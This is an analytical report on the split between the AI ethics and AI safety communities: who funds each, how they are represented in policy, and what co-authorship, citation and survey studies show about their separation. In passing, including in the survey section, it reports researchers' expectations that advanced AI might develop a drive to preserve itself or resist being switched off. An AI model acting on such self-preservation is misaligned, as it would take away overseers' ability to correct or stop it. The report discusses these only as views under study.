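Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the clearest exception. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had spent years collecting mistakes by language models, which *Understanding Understanding* cites as evidence for a somewhat milder scepticism than Bender and Koller's. He still signed the pause letter, because he thought a system could do great harm without being intelligent if millions of people used it and nobody could rely on it. He saw language models' lack of understanding as part of what made them dangerous. After Hinton left Google, Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton still disagreed about the technology but had come to agree that the risks were serious, both soon and later.

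LeCun is an exception of another kind. He doubted language models and dismissed catastrophe, which he called "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He agreed with Bender on both questions but was not part of the AI ethics community. He worked for one of the companies it criticised, and in 2020 he and Gebru had quarrelled on Twitter over his claim that biased data were what made a face-generating system biased. His doubts also led him to tell The Hub that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and he said he would worry about them if he thought that making them bigger would produce human-level intelligence.

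Melanie Mitchell held the familiar sceptical combination of views, but she reached it by studying human concepts, and her paper with Krakauer leaves open whether machines understand in some way of their own. In February 2021, before ChatGPT existed, she argued against Russell in a debate on whether the quest for "true AI" was one of the great existential risks (CHAI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). According to Complexity Digest's *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), the case against the motion was that AI was nowhere near the human talent for understanding and might never get there.

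Russell belongs to the safety community, but his argument doesn't depend on whether language models understand. It concerns machines that pursue badly specified objectives, and he had set it out in *Human Compatible* in 2019, before GPT-3. In 2023 he called LLMs one piece of the puzzle of general AI and said that nobody knew whether they had developed goals of their own, which he saw as a reason to stop and find out.

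These eight people are not a representative sample, since several are well known because their views are unusual. The 2022 survey is better evidence about ordinary researchers, and its results are similar. Michael and colleagues found a loose group of optimists about language models and a loose group of pessimists, but warned that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps". Whether someone thought LLMs understood was a weak predictor of whether they feared catastrophe in 2023. It was a much weaker predictor of whether they belonged to the ethics community, because many sceptics about understanding, including LeCun, had no connection with that community.

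Bengio and LeCun had shared a prize for the same line of research, and both thought that language models lacked something essential that researchers would eventually supply. They took opposite sides in Toronto because LeCun was confident that people would keep control of the resulting machines and Bengio was not.

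## Money, institutions and who gets heard, 2014 to 2026

Most of the people who quarrelled in 2023 already had different employers and donors years before the disputes over language models began. Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. In 2017 Crawford, who had called existential worries a distraction, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University with Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists both centres as the work of a single AI community that wanted the technology to do good. But the centres depended on different funders, and the division may have followed the funding rather than opinions about meaning.

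### Who pays for AI safety

The Future of Life Institute began in 2014, and in January 2015 Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre about $5.6 million in 2016. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board. People who feared advanced AI were thus helping to fund an organisation that was trying to build it, in the hope of making OpenAI more careful.

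Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 because it was handling money for more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $1 billion that year across all its causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its giving on AI has grown faster than the total. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The organization expected these commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

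The same funder still spends heavily on people who are alive now. In July 2026, GiveWell announced in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had committed $1 billion to GiveWell's work of finding charities that save and improve lives cheaply. This is good evidence against the claim that the funder cares only about the far future, but it doesn't address the ethics community's complaint about research money, because grants for malaria programmes don't fund audits of welfare software.

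The FTX Future Fund was a second large funder for most of 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set it up that February and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. FTX also put about $500 million into Anthropic. In September the fund offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* lists the fund's estimates, including a 15% chance that, if someone built AGI by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control over it. An analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35% would win $500,000. The fund also estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, and offered a prize for an argument that moved that figure to 10% or 45%.

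FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some recipients had to worry about returning their money, and FTX's bankruptcy managers went to court for information about $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety, which had since published the one-sentence statement on extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's largest gift also came in cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. The Musk Foundation's donation that year was tiny by comparison, although newspapers called the pause letter "Musk-backed".

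The other big source of money for safety research is the companies that build the models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all employ safety researchers, and nobody publishes what this costs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could afford to train a language model. Now a researcher who wants to study the inner workings of the best models usually has to work for their developer or get its permission.

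These sources of money affect which questions people study. Bo and colleagues found that past grants, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, had mainly gone to technical work, and that supervisors often discouraged junior researchers who wanted to study how people use AI. Some of these researchers hid their interest. Industry papers also attract more citations than academic ones, and until very recently companies published mostly on what models can do.

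It is harder to show that company pay changes anyone's view of the danger. Someone paid by a laboratory has an obvious reason to prefer making a model safe to not building it. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the risks without considering the effect on the company, which suggests that a salary can keep people from saying the danger is large. If company pay biases safety researchers, it probably makes them less critical of their employers, but the distraction argument is sound only if it makes them more alarmed.

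### Who pays for AI ethics

Much of the AI ethics community works in universities, and tenure let Bender criticise Google more safely than Gebru could. For a while technology companies were the other main employer. Google's dismissals in 2020 and 2021 made those jobs look precarious, and other companies later cut similar teams. Twitter cut its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven by the end of 2022. In March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest, although it kept its separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023.

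Safety teams weren't secure either. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. But safety researchers who lost their jobs could usually find work at a rival laboratory or a non-profit with a large grant, while ethics researchers had fewer options. Ethics researchers who left the companies also had a personal reason to distrust those companies.

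Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after she announced that Google had ended her employment. It started with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and other donors. These funders had worked on civil rights, labour or democracy long before they took an interest in AI, and they tend to see it as the latest setting for old injustices. An institute that depends on them therefore has much more reason to study data workers than superintelligence.

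Ford, MacArthur and the Kapor Foundation were also among the ten foundations that announced Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing the influence of the technology's wealthy developers. The foundations chose five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* explains that "security" covers driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, which is very different from what a safety researcher would mean by the word.

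Each foundation makes its own grants in these areas, which account for most of the $500 million, and a smaller fund is shared. MacArthur, for instance, counted $10 million of its own grants towards the effort in *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The shared fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). AI Now, DAIR, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pulitzer Center and six others received $500,000 each (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). Another $3 million went to a project that Data & Society leads on how communities can have a say in AI, with meetings in public libraries. The remaining $10 million of this round was for an open call that summer.

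### Comparing the totals

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed about 700 times as much to AI safety as DAIR received from Humanity AI's first round. The gap is real but easy to exaggerate, because the published totals count different things. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports two more large pledges for public-interest AI.

| Source | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
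| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same, partly a forecast |
| Humanity AI, from October 2025 | $500 million | A five-year promise by ten foundations, including work on education and the arts |
| Humanity AI, May 2026 | Over $18 million | First grants from the shared fund, including the open call |
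| Current AI, launched in Paris in 2025 | $400 million | Opening funds, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $73.5 million | "AI for humanity" grants to 144 organisations |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $350 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to commit $1 billion in 2026, though a commitment made in one year may pay for several years of work. Much of the Humanity AI money will go to journalists, schools and artists who would not call themselves AI ethics researchers. The same is true of money from Current AI and the McGovern Foundation. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* criticizes such initiatives for funding awareness of the problem rather than checks on the systems.

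The safety figures are incomplete in another way, because *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only the grants that Coefficient Giving has published, and there is no known total for the rest. The bulletin also lists smaller funds, such as one that began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Wages are probably the largest omission on both sides, since tallies of AI ethics funding leave out professors who study discrimination on a university salary, and tallies of philanthropy leave out safety researchers at Anthropic.

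Philanthropists have given much more to AI safety than to AI ethics, and the gap was growing in 2026. AI safety would still have received more after any plausible correction for the arts grants or for unpublished grants.

### How a community keeps itself going

Funding can support more of a field than its experiments. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how the safety community formed and kept going. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began with the FTX Future Fund to find out who did safety work. They then studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

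The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills well. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models because she wants to reduce the risk from them. In the evenings she reads forum posts on how to make them safer. No one deceives or pressures her, but all the advice she gets comes from the same network.

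Ahmed told Overthink that recruits came mostly from computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and had read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on each other's work quickly. The community also had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. In an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed described outsiders who came for the money, including computer science professors who used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and thought of the money as just another grant. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, whereas medical and tobacco research have rules about disclosing funders.

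*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) largely accepts this description, including the reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that safety researchers publish their evidence in a form outsiders can check.

Ahmed and colleagues explicitly left other communities out, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusual. AI ethics also has its own conferences, favourite books and sympathetic foundations. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that she had collected work on power that was proving hard to get published, and that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Ahmed had earlier worked at AI Now. None of this makes the findings wrong, but a safety researcher could describe the special issue in much the same terms that Ahmed and colleagues use for the forums.

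Explaining how a belief spreads also does not show whether it is true. The student in the example might have been persuaded by a good argument, which would also spread through a campus group.

The community was less uniform than its recruitment suggests. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 people in the field disagreed about what would work and what mistakes the field had made. Some cited its insularity or its support for the leading AI companies, and others thought calling for a pause had been unhelpful.

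### From *Wired* to TESCREAL

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru's article in *Wired*, appeared on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT and about three weeks after FTX collapsed. Gebru argued that wealthy donors who feared a hostile superintelligence had funded both the companies racing to build one and the research meant to make it safe. Meanwhile, she wrote, the models were built on work taken from artists and on badly paid labour, and they spread stereotypes. In her view, the donors' money was setting the direction of the whole field, including what students at elite universities chose to work on.

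The OpenAI grant and FTX's stake in Anthropic are solid evidence for the first part. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* show that safety advocates disagreed about whether such deals were wise. The article's argument does not depend on language models lacking understanding, because a donor who helps start a race is at least partly responsible for it either way.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then tried to explain why people had wanted to build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, and published a paper on it in *First Monday* in 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes that people or their successors will outgrow human biology and spread into space. Rationalism here means the community around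 Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.

Torres, who had spent ten years in this movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI but not why anyone founded DeepMind or OpenAI. In Torres's account, the founders believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, an idea they had met in the same movement that produced the safety community now warning about their companies. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI.

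Gebru and Torres make a more serious charge, tracing the wish to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement, and that the movement uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres also objects that "existential risk" covers more than extinction. A future in which people survive in comfort but never become anything more might count as a catastrophe, which many people who signed a statement about extinction would not expect.

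Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine close to effective altruism, grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, but both assume that AI matters enormously and that minds descended from humanity could spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of the label's seven ideas as accepting the rest. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space.

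Torres partly agrees, and said in the interview with Hendrix that many people at these companies reject the ideologies or don't know about them. But the label is often used more loosely. *Whose Safety?* (2026), published two and a half years after the interview, still uses it to describe the intellectual roots of the safety movement as a whole. Some targets have proudly adopted the label, including Andreessen, as Ethan Zuckerman noted in a Prospect column. Zuckerman himself used the term critically and argued that doomers and accelerationists were about equally remote from ordinary problems.

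The eugenics argument has the same weakness as any argument from origins. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but that doesn't discredit an audit that uses statistics to show that face recognition fails on darker-skinned women. The history matters if the prejudice still influences people today, for example in how they define intelligence or whose futures they imagine. Gebru and Torres say it does, and readers can check that against what those people write and do. Their claim doesn't bear on whether a capable system with badly chosen goals would resist being switched off.

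Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who believe that AI might kill everybody within 30 years will worry about it even without a theory of future generations, while others will worry more about something like climate change. This is right about most of the people who signed the extinction statement, but it is less convincing about grantmaking, because a funder that counts trillions of future people can justify spending on a much smaller risk than one that doesn't.

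### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 the political news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for technology policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some of the fellows worked for people drafting AI rules. Critics told Politico that the network was pushing policymakers to focus on speculative dangers and to require licences that would suit the largest companies, some of which had financial or personal ties to Open Philanthropy.

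Horizon denied that it used fellows to push an agenda, and Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship was separate from its own work. Outside organisations have long paid for staff in Congress, which has few technical experts of its own. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has sent scientists there since 1973. Horizon was unusual because so much of its money came from one funder with a known view of the risk from AI, at a time when few people in Congress knew much about the technology.

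Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views this kept out. He gave no source for the figure. The reporting established who paid the fellows, but not that any office took a different position because of one. Senators who already worried about AI may have been the most likely to ask for a fellow. By May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators had included a section on guarding against AI risks in its plan for AI policy. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) took this as a sign of the community's political influence.

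### Two public institutes change their names

Safety advocates' clearest success was in Britain. The government announced an AI Safety Institute at its international summit in November 2023 and hired experienced safety researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute's first plans also covered harms to society such as bias and misinformation. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute that month, and in 2024 appointed Paul Christiano to lead the institute's safety work.

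In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The following month *Wired* reported that the US AI Safety Institute had sent outside scientists a new research agreement. The institute had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked the scientists to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

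The ethics community lost more from these changes. Britain explicitly dropped bias, the community's central subject, and the American government began using the word "bias" to complain about left-wing politics. The word "safety" was dropped too, but the safety community kept much of its work because security agencies have a use for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. The British institute also continued to fund research on the alignment of advanced AI through its Alignment Project.

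Neither community had much say in the decision, and safety advocates had not asked for bias to be dropped, so it would be odd to call this a victory for AI safety over AI ethics. Politicians who wanted growth and national security took what they could use from AI safety and very little from AI ethics.

### Did money make the division?

The timing of the split fits an explanation based on money and social networks much better than one based on disputes over understanding. Musk and Open Philanthropy were paying for safety research by 2015, Crawford complained about it in 2016, and Bender and Koller did not publish their octopus thought experiment until 2020. Separate funding also helps explain why the two groups stayed apart, because people meet at the conferences and fellowships their funders support. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that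 researchers in each community mostly write papers with others in the same community.

Judging by what they published, funders did not select people by their views on whether language models understand. The Future Fund offered prizes for work on when AGI would arrive and whether people would lose control of it. Humanity AI's priorities concern workers, schools and democracy. A researcher could have applied to either funder regardless of how much they thought GPT-3 understood.

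Funders' existing views influenced where the money went. The Future Fund had estimated its probabilities before it made its grants, and DAIR's donors already cared about civil rights. If people seek out funders who share their view of the future, money and opinion will go together even if no grant ever changed anyone's mind.

FTX's collapse came closest to testing whether a rich donor was holding the safety community together. If he was, the community should have shrunk when he went to prison. In 2022, Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, and she later told Hendrix that the opposite had happened. This is only weak evidence that the ideas did not depend on the money, because Open Philanthropy was still funding the community and ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed.

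Researchers' views on whether language models understand don't follow who pays them very closely. Google employed Gebru, Hinton and Agüera y Arcas at the same time, though they have not all agreed on the question. LeCun kept doubting language models while Meta, his employer, spent billions on them.

Researchers who study the divide mostly name funding as one cause among several. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but say measuring incentives would take fieldwork they did not do. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, accepts that financial interests contribute but puts more weight on an older disagreement about knowledge. In that disagreement, some researchers treat a model as a device whose abilities can be measured in isolation, while others think its behavior only makes sense together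 with the people and institutions around it. This is close to the dispute over whether language models understand, so that dispute plays a larger part in Johnson's account than in one based on the funding record.

Money explains the size of the two communities, and why one of them had fellows in Congress, better than it explains what their members believe. Testing this properly would require tracking people who changed funders to see whether their opinions changed before or after the switch. Torres is one such person and, by Brennan's account, left after becoming convinced that longtermism was harmful.

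## How separate the two communities are in the research record

If separate funders, employers and conferences kept the two communities apart, their members should rarely write papers together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of co-author ties were between people on the same side. The separation is real, but the way they sorted people into sides probably exaggerates it.

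### Measuring separation

Suppose authors A, B and C work on safety and D, E and F on ethics. A, B and C have all written papers with one another. D has written with E, E with F, and C with D. Five of these six co-authorship ties join members of the same group, so homophily, the share of ties within groups, is 83%.

The figure is three out of four for safety authors alone and two out of three for ethics authors alone. Both are lower than the overall figure because the tie between C and D counts against both groups but only once in the total. The real figures follow the same pattern, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

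To estimate how much homophily chance alone would produce, a researcher can keep the ties fixed and shuffle the six labels many times. In this small network, the average would be 40%. Roytburg and Miller did this with their network, and its actual homophily was well above the shuffled results.

They also counted the steps between people. A reaches D in two steps, through C, and F in four. Every pair on the same side is connected within two steps, but only four of the nine pairs with one author from each side are. All the paths between the sides run through C and D, so the two groups would have no connection if C had never joined the field.

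In a network of 4,564 authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from AI ethics and one from AI safety were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The appendix to Roytburg and Miller's 2025 version gives more detail.

| Pairs connected within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Five steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
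| Seven steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, the two sides are clearly apart. But at five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author. The network looks more like a well-connected safety group and a scattered ethics group than two closed camps. Roytburg and Miller hide this difference by comparing the mixed pairs with the average of the safety pairs and the ethics pairs. By seven steps, the gap between the mixed pairs and that average is no longer statistically significant.

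### How the study sorted people

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, this search had a false positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove irrelevant papers. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

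This check covered only whether a paper belonged in the collection. Keywords determined whether it counted as safety or ethics. "Interpretability" and "explainability" were safety keywords and "transparency" was an ethics keyword, although all three could describe the same paper on why a bank's software refused someone a loan. "Testing" was also a safety keyword. Many of the study's safety authors may therefore be engineers who work on reliability and have never worried about losing control of AI.

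Papers with keywords from both lists counted as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, but 51.0% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. So about half of these authors don't clearly belong to either side.

The rules also mean that someone with a purely safety record can't have written a paper with someone whose record is purely ethics, because their joint paper would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every co-authorship between the two communities must therefore involve somebody with a mixed record, and the calculation must have put at least some of those people on one side to arrive at 83.1%.

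Co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together, which makes their labels more likely to match. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between a shared paper and a shared label. True homophily is probably lower than 83.1%. Finding out how much lower would require labelling authors another way, such as by asking them.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. They still lie on 52.9% when the authors' field labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration would therefore exist however the authors were labelled, because a few people write with a great many others. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero with both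 the real and the shuffled labels, because all 46 were among those removed.

The period the data cover is a bigger problem for explaining what caused the division. The data begin in 2020, the year of the octopus paper, and the main results pool all the years together, so they can't show whether researchers on the two sides wrote together more often before the dispute over language models began. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That fits the history of funding, but co-authorship data can't show why researchers didn't work together.

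### Whether they discuss each other

Researchers can read and answer each other's work without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such exchanges in 3,555 papers, in a study first released in March 2026 and revised in October. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the proceedings of the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

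GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so a paper can be one of four types, depending on whether each score is high or low. Of the papers with full text available, 95.4% scored low on both. The other 163 divide as follows.

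| Type | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confronting | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Coexisting | Low | High | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Bridging | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores don't show whether anyone refused. GPT-6 Luna was instructed to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field, even if both fields study its topic. That score could go to a researcher who audits a hiring tool and has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

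The figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison to other neighbouring fields. Perhaps 95% of heart surgery papers don't engage with public health researchers' positions either. A fair number of authors do know the other literature, since 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to it at least once, usually in passing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scoring by rating 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare types and 100 random papers from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two coders would agree half the time by chance but agree three quarters of the time, kappa is 0.5.

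Kappa was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the judgements were no longer independent. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out that the model missed engagement in, say, 3% of all the papers. That would add about 100 papers to the 163, though engagement would still be rare.

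Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. This fits the tone of the public quarrels in 2023, but part of the gap may come from the kinds of writing in the two collections. FAccT and AIES publish essays and critiques, while much of the safety collection is technical work, and a paper on a new training method rarely has space to dispute another field's views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing.

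One of their two examples of confrontation is Raji and colleagues' argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that deployed systems often lack. That argument is at least related to the dispute over understanding. The other example, Gebru and Torres's version of the distraction argument, does not depend on that dispute.

The topics of the ethics papers are better evidence that little of the field's work concerns understanding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the risks each paper addresses. Bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, hype and overpromising 40 times, and excessive anthropomorphism 16 times. They had no category for whether models understand.

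There is also some evidence that the fields are converging. Titles and abstracts in the two collections have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may recently have made all papers sound more alike. But if the quarrel over language models had driven the two fields' research apart, we would expect their papers to have become less similar.

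### What researchers say about themselves

Published papers are an indirect guide to what researchers believe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked them directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

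The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Agreement that researchers should be concerned extended well beyond this cluster, to 77% of all respondents.

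The clusters do not correspond to AI ethics and AI safety, though they resemble the popular picture of two camps. Field sorted respondents into academics, industry staff and safety researchers, with no category for ethics. Industry staff were the most inclined to call the risks overstated (3.57 on average, compared with 1.57 for safety researchers). In 2023 LeCun would have fitted the tool cluster well, but Bender would have objected to many of its members' other views, including their wish for general AI sooner.

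Field suggests that some scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage on AI during the survey.

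The survey had no statement about whether language models understand. The closest one was that existing methods can produce AGI, which safety researchers rated 3.57 on average and academics rated 2.40. This fits the link between expecting a lot from current AI and fearing it, though one respondent said language models have "a broad understanding" but no motives.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting from both communities, to find out why so little work on AI risk involves studying people. Most participants came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Researchers from technical, social, governance and philosophical backgrounds largely agreed on the severity of four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions. Technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines.

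The interviewees mostly attributed the gap between safety and ethics to the two communities' lack of access to each other's knowledge and contacts. One who wanted to work with specialists in human-centred AI found it hard to meet any. Another said that even at this conference "the safety groups have money and presence".

Cost also leads people to use different methods. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI because it would have cost $300,000. These reasons could plausibly keep two groups apart without any quarrel. But a conference meant to unite safety and ethics probably attracts the members of each group who are friendliest to the other, rather than those who think the other side is a fraud.

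### The study nobody has done

None of these four studies tests whether a researcher's view on understanding predicts which community they join. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly left out disagreements about the nature of AI. The 2022 survey of language researchers covered both understanding and catastrophe and found at most a weak link between views on the two, but it did not record whether respondents belonged to the ethics or the safety community.

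To answer the question, researchers could start with people who haven't yet joined either community, such as new doctoral students in computer science, linguistics, philosophy and the social sciences. They would ask the students separate questions about language models' competence, grounding, world models and communicative intent. They would also ask how capable the students expect AI to become, whose suffering they think should be addressed first and how far they trust technology companies. The researchers would repeat the questions every year and record each student's supervisor, funder, co-authors and conferences.

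If the dispute helps cause the division, students who start out sceptical that language models understand should join the ethics community more often than less sceptical classmates with the same training, moral priorities and distrust of companies. If the dispute only reflects the division, students' initial views should predict little about which community they join, and their opinions should move towards those of their colleagues afterwards. A study of pairs of researchers from the two sides who wrote together before 2020 could test whether the dispute deepened an older split. If it did, pairs who came to disagree about understanding should have stopped writing together sooner than pairs who didn't.

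The link may be weak, so the study would have to be large. It would need about 780 people, seven times as many as Field had, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. It would have to recruit more than that to allow for students who leave research.

A cheaper experiment could test within weeks whether people use claims about understanding to mark which side they are on. Researchers would all read the same paragraph on whether language models understand, but half would see it under the name of a well-known ethics researcher and half under the name of a well-known safety researcher. If their agreement depended heavily on the name, they would be using the claim at least partly as a marker.

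## Whether the division weakened policy coalitions, 2023 to 2026

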